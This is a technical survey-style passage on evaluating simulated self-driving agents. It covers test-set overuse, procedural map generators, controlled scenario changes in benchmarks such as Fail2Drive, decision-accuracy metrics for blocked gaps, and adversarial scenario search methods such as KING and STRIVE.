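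A team can also spoil a sound test set by using it too often to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose 20 versions each have a true success rate of 75% on new scenes. On 200 test scenes, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If this variation is independent across versions, the best of the 20 will score about 81% on average, so a team that picks it and reports that score overstates its success rate by about 6 points. In practice, the versions tend to fail in the same scenes, which makes the bias smaller, but it is always upward.

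The standard precaution is to use a third range of seeds, the validation set, to choose between versions. The team then runs the final version on the test set once. If someone looks at the test scores early, the team can generate a new test set in a procedural simulator with almost no effort.

### Scenes the generator cannot produce

Even a well-run test on new seeds covers only what the generator can make. An agent that does as well on new MetaDrive maps as on its training maps has still never encountered a pedestrian. Its test score is a fair estimate of how it will do on more maps of the same kind, but not of its robustness in general. In MetaDrive, adding generated training maps did not improve results on real Waymo scenes.

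Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, measured how much changing the map generator can affect an agent's performance, using a simulated indoor robot instead of a car. They built four generators, including one that scatters obstacles over an open floor and one that makes mazes. They trained agents on each generator separately and on all four together, with three training runs per setup, and tested every agent on 1,000 new maps per generator. The agents trained among scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new scattered-obstacle maps but only 3.3% of mazes, where they drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. Testing them only on new seeds from their training generator would have missed this failure.

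Part of that drop occurs because mazes are harder, even for agents that trained on them, which succeeded on only 75.1% of new mazes. With their score as the benchmark, about 24 points of the 96-point drop reflect the difficulty of mazes and about 72 points reflect the lack of practice in them. Training on all four generators raised success on mazes to 76.7% and kept it at 99.1% among scattered obstacles. But those agents are familiar with all four generators, so a tester would need a fifth to see how they handle something new.

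Agents can also fail in situations that were rare in training. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 test scenes in which their 2025 agents reached every goal, and moved the goals behind the cars. The success rate fell to 53.5%. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn, and most of those that reversed were pulling out of a parking space. After 15 minutes of extra training on the 13 altered scenes, the success rate rose to 100%. The agents can therefore learn the manoeuvre quickly, but they were tested on the same scenes they had just trained on, so this result is not evidence that they can do it elsewhere.

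Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that relying purely on procedural generation to design benchmarks is not conducive to progress. In driving, one drawback is that a new seed changes the bends, junctions and traffic all at once, so when the agent crashes, the tester doesn't know which of them it couldn't handle.

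## Changing one factor at a time

To find out what an agent couldn't handle, a tester changes one factor in a scene and keeps everything else the same. Running more random scenes is no substitute, because possible causes of failure tend to occur together in them. For example, an agent might fail in 40% of scenes with heavy traffic and 5% of scenes with light traffic, regardless of the road layout. If 70% of scenes with a roundabout have heavy traffic, compared with 15% of other scenes, the agent will fail in about 30% of roundabout scenes and 10% of the rest. Roundabouts will then look about three times as dangerous, even though they don't cause any of the failures.

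*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) includes a comparison in which two factors changed at once. Its agent scored 28.6 on CARLA's official validation routes, which are in a map called Town 13, but only 13.4 when trained without data from that map. Leaving out Town 13 made the test roads unfamiliar, but it also made the training data less varied, because the map had supplied almost 40% of it. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the drop each change caused.

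Long routes also make a low score harder to explain. The validation routes average 12.4 kilometres and contain 36 kinds of traffic situation, so a low score can have dozens of causes. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the Bench2Drive benchmark from 220 short routes with one situation each. When an agent fails on one of these routes, the tester knows which situation it failed in, such as a construction site in the lane, but not which part of the situation it got wrong.

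### Editing the agent's input

PlanT 2.0 is a privileged agent that learned to drive by imitating a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite. It reads a list of objects, each with a position, size, orientation and speed, instead of camera images. A tester can therefore move or delete a single object and see what path the agent plans next. Making the same edit in a camera image or lidar scan without changing anything else is much harder.

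Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a construction site made up of a large warning sign with traffic cones behind it. When they moved the site into the opposite lane, the agent still planned a path around it, as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the sign in the agent's lane but deleted the cones, it planned to drive straight into the sign. It had learned to swerve when it detected cones in a familiar arrangement, but not that a car can't drive through occupied space.

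They also rotated the ego vehicle while it waited behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic to pass. At 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, though the oncoming cars were still there. The expert in the training data only turned to pass an obstacle when the road was clear, so the agent had learned to treat the angle as a signal to go.

These are open-loop tests, however. In real driving, the agent might correct a bad plan a fraction of a second later, and some of the edited situations might never come up. It takes a closed-loop test to find out whether such flaws cause crashes.

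### Pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA's Town 13. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation or, sometimes, just an open road. The other has the same road, starting point, goal and traffic settings, plus one deliberate change that CARLA's standard situations don't include. Each place appears once on each side of the comparison, so the results aren't skewed by some places being harder to drive than others.

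The 17 kinds of change fall into four categories. The last column of this table gives the average relative change in performance for the four strongest learned agents. Performance is the harmonic mean of the driving score $D$ and the success rate $S$, $2DS/(D+S)$, which is low if either is low.

| Category | Example | Correct response | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects | A construction site in the opposite lane | Drive on as normal | −4% |
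| New reasons to brake | A deer crosses instead of a pedestrian | Brake | −7% |
| New obstacles to steer around | A construction site without its warning sign | Steer around it | −34% |
| New behaviour | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait | −54% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned agents and a rule-based expert, with three runs per route. The success rates were:

| Agent | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Fall in points | Relative fall |
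|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Privileged | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
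| Rule-based expert | Privileged | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The paper's headline result is an average fall in success of 22.8% for the learned agents. This is a relative fall. As *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, writes it out, the change in a measure $M$ is

$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{changed}} - M_{\text{ordinary}}}{M_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

The average fall is 15.0 percentage points. Agents compare differently depending on whether the fall is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting success rate. TransFuser++ lost twice as many points as UniAD, but UniAD has the larger relative fall, only because it started from a much lower success rate.

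PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop by either measure, and on the changed routes it did worse than TransFuser++, which has to find objects with its own sensors. Since PlanT 2.0 is privileged, poor perception can't explain its failures. The cones also mattered in closed-loop driving, where PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean dropped from 100 to 0 in construction sites that kept the warning sign but lost the cones. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and dropped from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. An average over many construction sites would have hidden that these two agents depend on different objects.

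Blocked roads caused some of the worst failures. On some routes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the agent has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its harmonic mean on these routes, and TransFuser++ lost 26.7%. On other routes, a large wall stands across the road, and in four cases out of five it has a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The scores of all four stronger agents fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text), planned its path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ didn't react to the wall either, although its lidar measures distance, which a picture shouldn't affect.

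SimLingo also did badly when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane, colliding in 87% of runs. When it described its driving in text, it often mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The agents coped much better with new reasons to brake. They stopped for many of the animals, though HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

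The expert's nearly constant score is good evidence that the changed routes are drivable. It is weaker evidence that they are fair to an agent that has never encountered them, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new situations.

Some pairs also isolate a cause better than others. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer changes the appearance of what the agent must brake for, but not the task. The blocked roads, however, are paired with open roads where the agent only has to follow its lane, so the drop in performance reflects both the unfamiliar obstacle and the added difficulty of having to stop. The 100 pairs are also spread over 17 kinds of change, so the result for any one kind is based on about six pairs.

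### How the driving score can favour a collision

In Fail2Drive, an agent that waits at a blockage can finish the route once the simulator clears it. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tests what happens when the blockage stays. The researchers parked two cars on the shoulders of a CARLA road and moved them closer together in twelve steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to no gap at all. Each agent attempted each width three times, because CARLA doesn't repeat a run exactly even with the same seed.

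Stopping is the right decision at the four narrowest widths. TransFuser++, its successor TFv6 and the rule-based expert stopped in all twelve runs, with average driving scores between 37.8 and 40.6. SimLingo drove into the parked cars in all twelve runs but had a higher average of 52.2.

This can happen because a collision sometimes takes away fewer points than finishing the route adds. Suppose the blockage is 40% of the way along the route. An agent that stops there for good, without breaking a rule, scores 40. Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle, so an agent that hits one parked car, pushes past and finishes scores 60. If it hits both cars, it scores 36. Under the newer formula of the CARLA Leaderboard, the same two drives would score 58.8 and 41.7, both higher than stopping. If the blockage were 70% of the way along, stopping would score 70, higher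 than either drive under either formula. Where the tester parks the cars can therefore determine whether a safe agent ranks above a dangerous one.

It can also depend on what happens after the car hits something. BridgeDrive, another learned agent, never stopped at a blocked width either, and pushed one of the parked cars up to 55 metres, but its score averaged only 36.1. Gerstenecker and colleagues had noticed a related problem with PlanT 2.0, which often kept accelerating after a crash. This sometimes raised its score, because the car left the scene and resumed its route.

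According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Bench2Drive counts a run as a success only if the agent completes the route without any infraction. The success rate therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that stops at a permanent blockage from one that rams the cars, because both fail.

### Commitment and competence

Bulat and colleagues replace the single score with two curves. For each run, let $G = 1$ if the agent attempts the passage and $G = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $C = 1$ if it gets through without touching anything. At a gap of width $x$, the agent's commitment and competence are

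$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \Pr[G = 1 \mid x], \qquad P_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Pr[C = 1 \mid x].$$

Both should rise as the gap gets wider. To locate the rise, Bulat and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the runs,

$$\hat P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - x^*)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is and $x^*$, the boundary, is the width at which it crosses one half. If the agent fails at every width up to some point and succeeds at every width beyond it, there is no slope to fit, and the boundary is the midpoint between the two neighbouring widths. The expert, for example, refused every gap up to 3.02 metres and passed cleanly from 3.26 metres, so both of its boundaries are at 3.14 metres.

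TFv6 starts to attempt gaps at a width of 2.82 metres and to pass cleanly at 2.84, so it mostly attempts gaps it can manage. HiP-AD starts to attempt them at 2.19 metres but passes cleanly only from 2.51. Between those widths, it tends to attempt the gap and scrape a car. SimLingo attempts every width, including the closed road, and needs 3.38 metres to pass cleanly.

These profiles suggest different fixes. TFv6 refused 8 of its 24 runs at widths where it could have fitted, so it is somewhat too cautious. SimLingo needs to learn both when to stop and how to steer through.

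However, an agent's profile depends on the objects in the test. With the parked cars, HiP-AD managed narrower gaps than any other sensor-based agent, and SimLingo needed the widest. When street barriers and a vending machine formed the gap, SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any agent, and HiP-AD needed 2.85 metres, the widest. A tester who used only one set of objects would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which of the two steers more precisely.

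### Certifying a gap as passable or blocked

To judge an agent's decisions, the tester needs to know the right decision at each gap width. A reference driver such as Fail2Drive's expert can't determine this, because it may fail at a gap that another agent can manage. In one of the new tests, a vending machine sticks out into the lane and always leaves at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, so a tester relying on the expert would have labelled these scenes impossible, but HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36.

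Bulat and colleagues therefore measure each gap to certify whether the vehicle can fit through. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and they add 23 centimetres on each side for the mirrors and a safety margin, so only gaps of at least 2.30 metres count as passable. Their software checks the geometry to within 5 millimetres, then places the objects in the simulator and checks that they stay in place. Of 23 objects they considered for one test, seven passed the geometric check but then tipped over, rolled away or sank through the road in the simulator.

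Two of the tests need a different certificate because the agent has to turn left at a junction through a gap in oncoming traffic. To find the usable window, the tester measures the usual time between the arrivals of successive cars and subtracts the time each car occupies the crossing. The certificate compares this window with the time the ego vehicle needs to cross, plus a margin of 0.5 seconds. Crossing takes about two seconds from a standstill and about one second if the car is already rolling.

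For example, if a car arrives every 4 seconds and occupies the crossing for 1 second, the agent has a 3-second window to cross. That is long enough to cross from a standstill, so the agent should go. If a car arrives every 1.8 seconds, the window is 0.8 seconds, and the agent should wait. A window of 1.8 seconds is long enough only if the agent is already moving, so Bulat and colleagues leave such cases out of the main score. They label the windows after the runs, based on the actual traffic, because cars in a congested simulation don't keep to the intended spacing.

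### Decision accuracy

With these labels, every run is right or wrong. The right outcome is a clean pass at a passable gap and a stop at a blocked one. Decision accuracy averages the two rates:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[G=1,\, C=1 \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[G=0 \mid \text{blocked}]\Big).$$

The test with the parked cars has eight passable widths and four blocked ones, which makes 24 passable runs and 12 blocked runs per agent. Say that an agent passes cleanly in 20 of the 24 and stops in all 12. Its decision accuracy is

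$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{20}{24} + \tfrac{12}{12}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.833 + 1) = 0.92.$$

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that always goes and never touches anything at the passable widths. Counting correct runs would give the second agent 24 out of 36, or 0.67, only because the test has more passable widths than blocked ones.

The next table covers the parked-car test and the two left-turn tests, the only driving tests in which stopping is sometimes the right decision. The driving score and decision accuracy are averages over these three tests.

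| Agent | Driving score | Stops at blocked gaps (of 12) | Waits for traffic (of 29) | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 79.8 | 12 | 13 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 12 | 6 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0, best of three versions | 72.6 | 3 | 0 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 12 | 0 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 11 | 0 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0 | 3 | 0.26 |

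The top three agents are the same by driving score and by decision accuracy, but the rankings differ below that. BridgeDrive has the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy. TransFuser++ has the lowest driving score, although it stopped at every blocked gap.

Even agents that reliably stop for parked cars seldom wait for moving ones. TransFuser++ never waited, and TFv6 waited at only 6 of the 29 windows that were too short. Every agent also set off at every usable window, so the learned agents seem to make little use of the gap's size when deciding whether to go. They often misjudged the crossing too. In one of the two tests, HiP-AD didn't cross cleanly at any of its six usable windows. The expert crossed cleanly at all of its usable windows, but it also set off at more than half of the ones that were too short.

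The labels depend on the declared margins. For instance, one gap labelled blocked is 2.07 metres wide, which is wider than the car, and one version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without contact. Bulat and colleagues recalculated the results with that gap counted as passable, and separately with traffic margins from 0 to 1 second. The expert kept the top place every time, with scores between 0.70 and 0.83, and TFv6 came next at 0.58 to 0.64. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never got above 0.33 and remained at the bottom. The agents in between (0.43 to 0.56) changed places. The order near the top is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TFv6 (0.53 to 0.68) overlaps with those of the expert and the best version of PlanT 2.0.

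Decision accuracy can also be misleading, because it can rise even when a robot gets worse at stopping for blocked gaps. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot that drives through gaps between shelves and pallets. After they trained it further on examples of good driving, its average decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. It now passed every passable gap cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked one. On obstacles kept out of the extra training, it had stopped in all 15 blocked runs before the training and collided in all 15 afterwards. A tester should therefore report the two halves of the formula separately.

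### Supervising an agent without retraining it

*AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct these failures by adding a supervisor around the agent rather than training the agent on them. A rule-based checker compares each path the agent proposes with a separate detector's picture of the scene. If the checker rejects every path, a vision-language model uses the camera image to choose one of fifteen prepared manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left. The checker then tests versions of that manoeuvre with different speeds and distances. If it rejects them all, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. After three failed attempts in total, the car brakes.

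On the changed routes of Fail2Drive, the supervisor raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 52.7% to 81.0%, UniAD's from 27.6% to 69.0%, and BridgeDrive's from 75.0% to 85.3%. Success rates rose less on the ordinary routes, so the gap between the two kinds of route narrowed for all three agents.

Liu and colleagues also added the parts one by one to SparseDriveV2, which alone succeeded on 63.4% of all routes, with 0.445 collisions per route. Adding only the checker cut collisions to 0.095 per route but lowered the success rate to 60.0%, because the car often braked and then got stuck. Correcting the detector's mistakes raised success to 74.0%, and the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4%. The manoeuvres also increased collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, since a car can hit something while driving around a blockage. When the supervisor read the true scene from the simulator instead,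 success reached 90.3%, so a good part of the remaining failures came from perception. Tight gaps were still difficult, and in many of them the car stopped safely but never found a way through.

The experiment changed the sensors and training data as well as the supervision. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 normally drive with cameras only, and the supervisor's detector adds lidar and radar. Liu and colleagues also trained new pedestrian and obstacle detectors on about 4,350 labelled CARLA frames. They did not measure how much of the gain came from these detectors.

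The results also don't account for response time, because the simulator pauses while the language model, Claude Opus 5, chooses a manoeuvre. A typical request took 4.7 seconds, and a real car at 10 metres per second would travel 47 metres in that time.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the driving model unchanged, but lets programmed skills take over part of the control, so a skill might set the speed while the model steers. Coding agents improved these skills between benchmarks by studying records of earlier runs. The system raised SimLingo's success rate over all 200 routes from 67.2% to 80.0% before the skills were improved using Fail2Drive runs, and to 92.0% afterwards.

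Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios. Huang and colleagues changed no network weights at that stage, but they adjusted the system's programs to the test, so its scenarios were no longer unfamiliar. The better estimate of the system's robustness to unfamiliar situations is therefore 80.0%. Some of the later improvement carried over to Longest6, a set of routes that they never used for revisions. On those routes, SimLingo's driving score was 22 by itself, 39 with the system before the Fail2Drive revisions, and 47 with the system after them.

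## Searching for roads and traffic that make the agent fail

In the parked-car test, Bulat and colleagues chose all twelve gap widths themselves. A tester who doesn't know where the agent is weak can have a program choose the conditions. The program runs a scenario, measures how close the agent came to failing, alters the scenario and tries again. Researchers use the term "adversarial scenario" for one chosen or optimized to make the agent fail.

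### The search problem

Let $\theta$ be the list of numbers that define a scenario, such as the speeds of the other cars, and let $\Theta$ be the set of permitted values. The safety margin $m(\theta)$ measures how close the agent came to failing, for example as the shortest distance between the ego vehicle and any other car during a closed-loop run. The search tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} m(\theta),$$

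and a margin below zero means a crash. Recording only whether the agent crashed would give the search little to go on, because a miss by 50 metres would look the same as a miss by 50 centimetres.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s. Another car is 40 metres ahead in the next lane, driving at a steady speed $v$, and after $t$ seconds it cuts in. The agent takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. If the closing speed is $u = 20 - v$, the shortest distance after the cut-in is

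$$m = 40 - ut - 0.5u - \frac{u^2}{8}.$$

The three subtracted terms are the distances that the ego vehicle gains before the cut-in, while the agent reacts, and while it brakes. The tester permits speeds from 12 to 20 m/s and times from 0 to 4 seconds. A simple search changes one number at a time and keeps any change that lowers $m$:

| Run | Time of cut-in | Speed of other car | Gap at cut-in | Shortest distance |
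|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 15 m/s | 30 m | 24.4 m |
| 2 | 3 s | 15 m/s | 25 m | 19.4 m |
| 3 | 3 s | 13 m/s | 19 m | 9.4 m |
| 4 | 3 s | 12 m/s | 16 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 | 3.75 s | 12 m/s | 10 m | −2.0 m (crash) |
| 6 | 4 s | 12 m/s | 8 m | −4.0 m (crash) |

If the tester drew times and speeds evenly from the permitted ranges instead, only about one cut-in in 200 would end in a crash.

Run 5 is the more useful of the two crashes because it exposes a real weakness, the agent's gentle braking. A driver who takes half a second to react, as the agent does, but brakes at 7 m/s² would get through run 5 with 1.4 metres to spare. That driver would still crash in run 6. However, a search that only minimizes distance will end at run 6, because it has the lower margin.

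Some methods search for the whole range of conditions that make an agent fail rather than the single worst case. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) trains a neural network to generate many settings in which the agent fails, meaning that its score is at or below a threshold. For a driving agent in CARLA, the paper varies the weather and the camera's height and tilt.

### Evolving road shapes

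*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Mueller and Fraser, 2019) describes one of the older methods, a tool called AsFault that uses a genetic algorithm to search for difficult roads without any traffic. The algorithm keeps a collection of roads, runs the agent on each, and makes new roads by combining and altering the ones that caused the most trouble. AsFault's roads caused up to twice as many lane departures as random roads. The tool needs only the car's position on the road, so it can test the agent as a black box, meaning the tester can't see its inner workings.

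AsFault's task became a yearly competition at the SBST software-testing workshop, later renamed SBFT. Each entry is a program that proposes each road as a series of points, which the organizers join into a smooth curve. A road must not cross itself, bend too sharply or leave the map. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) reports that one simulated test usually takes 30 to 40 seconds, so a three-hour search has time for only about 300 roads.

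The recent competitions are about using existing tests well. In the *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), programs had to select tests from stored collections, most of them made by genetic algorithms. In the *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026), programs had to order stored tests so that failures came early. The only entry reached the first failure in 38% of the simulation time that a random order needed, on average, but this average covers only the 5,941 of 41,600 test suites (14%) that it managed to order.

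### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure rather than the worst one. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, first applied it to a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose what the surroundings do at each time step, searching for the most probable series of events that ends in a failure. One variant finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which a company needs to know about before it replaces an old release with a new one.

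*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search. The deep reinforcement learning solver needed the simulator's internal state and a separate run for every starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) tried to remove both limitations.

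Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensor readings. It lost points at each step, with larger penalties for more unusual moves. If a run ended without a collision, the search lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the pedestrian. It therefore learned to cause a collision with the least unusual moves it could find.

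In most of the collisions, the car was not at fault. Typically the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. Corso and colleagues therefore added rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal definition of proper driving. Under RSS, a car with speed $v_1$ behind a car with speed $v_2$ needs a distance of at least

$$d = v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

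where $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ the highest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ the braking that RSS requires of the rear car, and $b_{\max}$ the hardest braking of the front car. If the distance is shorter, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once it has had time to react. With the new reward, the search got credit for a collision only if the car had broken the rules for long enough. Every collision it then found involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

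However, an agent can break the rules without causing the crash. In the cut-in example, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 1$ m/s² and both braking rates at 7 m/s², the safe distance is about 30 metres. The agent brakes at 4 m/s² when the rules require 7 m/s², so it is at fault under RSS in both crashes, but in run 6, braking as the rules require would not have prevented the crash.

### Gradients through a vehicle model

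The searches described so far rely only on the results of running each scenario. This becomes slow with several cars because there are so many numbers to choose. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) controls the steering and acceleration of up to four cars at 80 moments over 20 seconds, which means choosing up to $4 \times 80 \times 2 = 640$ numbers.

KING computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each number on the cost. The cost has three parts:

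$$\mathcal{C} = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{off}}.$$

The first term is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest adversary car. The other two are penalties for adversary cars that come too close to each other or to the edge of the road, weighted by $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. KING computes the gradient with a bicycle model, a simple set of equations for how a vehicle moves when it steers and accelerates. The agent still reacts in every run, but the gradient leaves out how its reaction would change, so KING doesn't need access to the agent's neural network.

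Hanselmann and colleagues tested AIM-BEV, a privileged agent that learned by imitation, on 80 routes in CARLA with one, two and four adversary cars. Each method had 180 seconds of computing time per route. KING found a valid crash in 82.5% of cases, compared with 66.7% for random search. Of the four more elaborate black-box methods, the best reached 68.3% and the other three did worse than random search. Including the agent's reaction in the gradient lowered KING's result to 75.8%, because each attempt took longer.

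KING also caused crashes in at least 80% of scenes for TransFuser, an agent that drives using camera and lidar. On routes with hand-written traffic situations, both agents collided in fewer than 20% of runs.

### Searching within a learned model of traffic

A bicycle model rules out movements that a car can't make, but it still allows some that no driver would make. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called STRIVE. The method first trains a neural network on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city traffic, to turn a short code for each car into a path for the next six seconds. The search then changes the codes instead of the paths, and penalizes codes that are unlikely in real traffic. The agent can be a black box, because the network learns to predict the agent's path and the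 search computes gradients through that prediction.

Rempe and colleagues tested a rule-based planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the path, and gave it the true positions of the other cars. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones. Many of the crashes were head-on or from behind, which revealed a basic flaw in the planner, its inability to change lanes.

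Newer versions use diffusion models, which here refine random noise step by step into paths for cars. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), the same network can plan the ego vehicle's path or, with guidance towards dangerous paths at each step, control an adversary. The tester picks one adversary car, the remaining cars follow the IDM, and the agent can react to all of them. *KG-ASG* (2026) narrows the search by first picking a likely type of collision and the cars to involve.

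### Adversary cars trained by reinforcement learning

The methods above usually search each scene from scratch. Another approach is to train an adversary driver once and reuse it in many scenes, where it can react to the agent while driving. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained an adversary in CARLA against one camera-driven car whose policy stayed fixed, then used it to test two such cars. The adversary had no access to the cars' networks or camera images. It learned, for example, to steer off the road while crossing a junction, a sight the other cars had not learned to handle. Retraining those cars with the adversary present reduced their collisions.

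If an adversary causes few crashes, the agent may be robust or the adversary may be weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) compared seven training algorithms and found that only some produced effective adversaries, so a tester should try more than one algorithm.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine the last two approaches in a system called CARS. They use reinforcement learning to further train a diffusion model of traffic to threaten the ego vehicle. CARS also reselects the adversary car at every step, since the first choice may drive out of range. It switched cars in 12 to 16% of runs.

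### UniAD and VAD in adversarial traffic

Most of these experiments used simulated images or gave the agent the true positions of objects. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests UniAD and VAD, which learned to drive from real camera images. It uses MetaDrive to simulate the traffic and a generative model to turn each moment into realistic camera images for the agent.

They ran each agent twice on more than 500 recorded traffic segments from Waymo. In the first run, the other cars followed their recorded paths, and the platform stored the agent's route. For the second run, a prediction model proposed 32 paths for one nearby car, and the platform chose the path with the highest score,

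$$p \cdot c^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J}, \qquad c = \gamma^{\,t_c - 1}.$$

Here $p$ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, $t_c$ is the time step at which it would hit the agent's stored route, $\gamma$ is a number below 1, $J$ measures how jerky the path is, and $w_c$ and $w_j$ are weights. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w_c = 1$, a path with probability 0.2 that collides at step 3 scores 0.16, and an equally smooth path with probability 0.3 that collides at step 11 scores 0.10. The platform would choose the less likely path because it collides sooner.

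| Measure | UniAD, recorded traffic | UniAD, adversarial | VAD, recorded traffic | VAD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| Average share of route completed | 90.5% | 67.9% | 84.8% | 64.8% |
| Driving score (0 to 1) | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

So a single hostile car roughly halved the number of completed segments. The driving score here is the share of the route completed multiplied by a driving-quality score, so it isn't comparable with CARLA's.

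The drop is hard to interpret for three reasons. Geng and colleagues don't report whether a good driver could have avoided the crashes, and a score that rewards early collisions favours crashes that leave little time to react. UniAD also detected objects less well in generated images, scoring 18.5 on a standard measure, compared with 37.9 in real ones. Both runs used generated images, but poor detection probably matters more when a car suddenly cuts in. Finally, the platform chose a path to suit each agent, so UniAD and VAD faced different traffic. Their adversarial scores therefore don't show which is more robust.

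### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

The main objection to adversarial search is that many of the crashes it finds are poor evidence of how robust the agent is. Some require behaviour that no real road user would show, and others would have been unavoidable for any driver. The search tends to favour such crashes because they are often the easiest way to lower the margin.

The simplest remedy is to reject scenarios that break fixed rules. KING rejects any crash in which an adversary car leaves the road or hits another adversary, and the road competitions reject roads that cross themselves. Such rules are easy to check, but they still allow a driver to swerve into oncoming traffic for no reason.

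Requiring traffic to resemble recorded traffic excludes more of these cases. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that used only a bicycle model, in scenes where both had caused a crash. STRIVE's adversary accelerated half as hard and left the drivable area less often (10.8% of scenes versus 16.5%). But the requirement can't be too strict, because the recordings contained no collisions. STRIVE therefore relaxes it for the car about to hit the ego vehicle, even though that car's behaviour most needs checking.

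The best evidence that a crash reveals a weakness in the agent is that another driver could have avoided it. Hanselmann and colleagues had a rule-based expert drive the scenes in which KING had caused a crash, and it failed in only about 20% of them. For STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues searched for a safe path after each crash and found one for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes. But both tests make crashes easier to avoid than they would be for a real driver, who can only react to what has happened so far. KING's expert uses privileged information to predict the other cars' movements, and STRIVE's search uses the adversary's full path.

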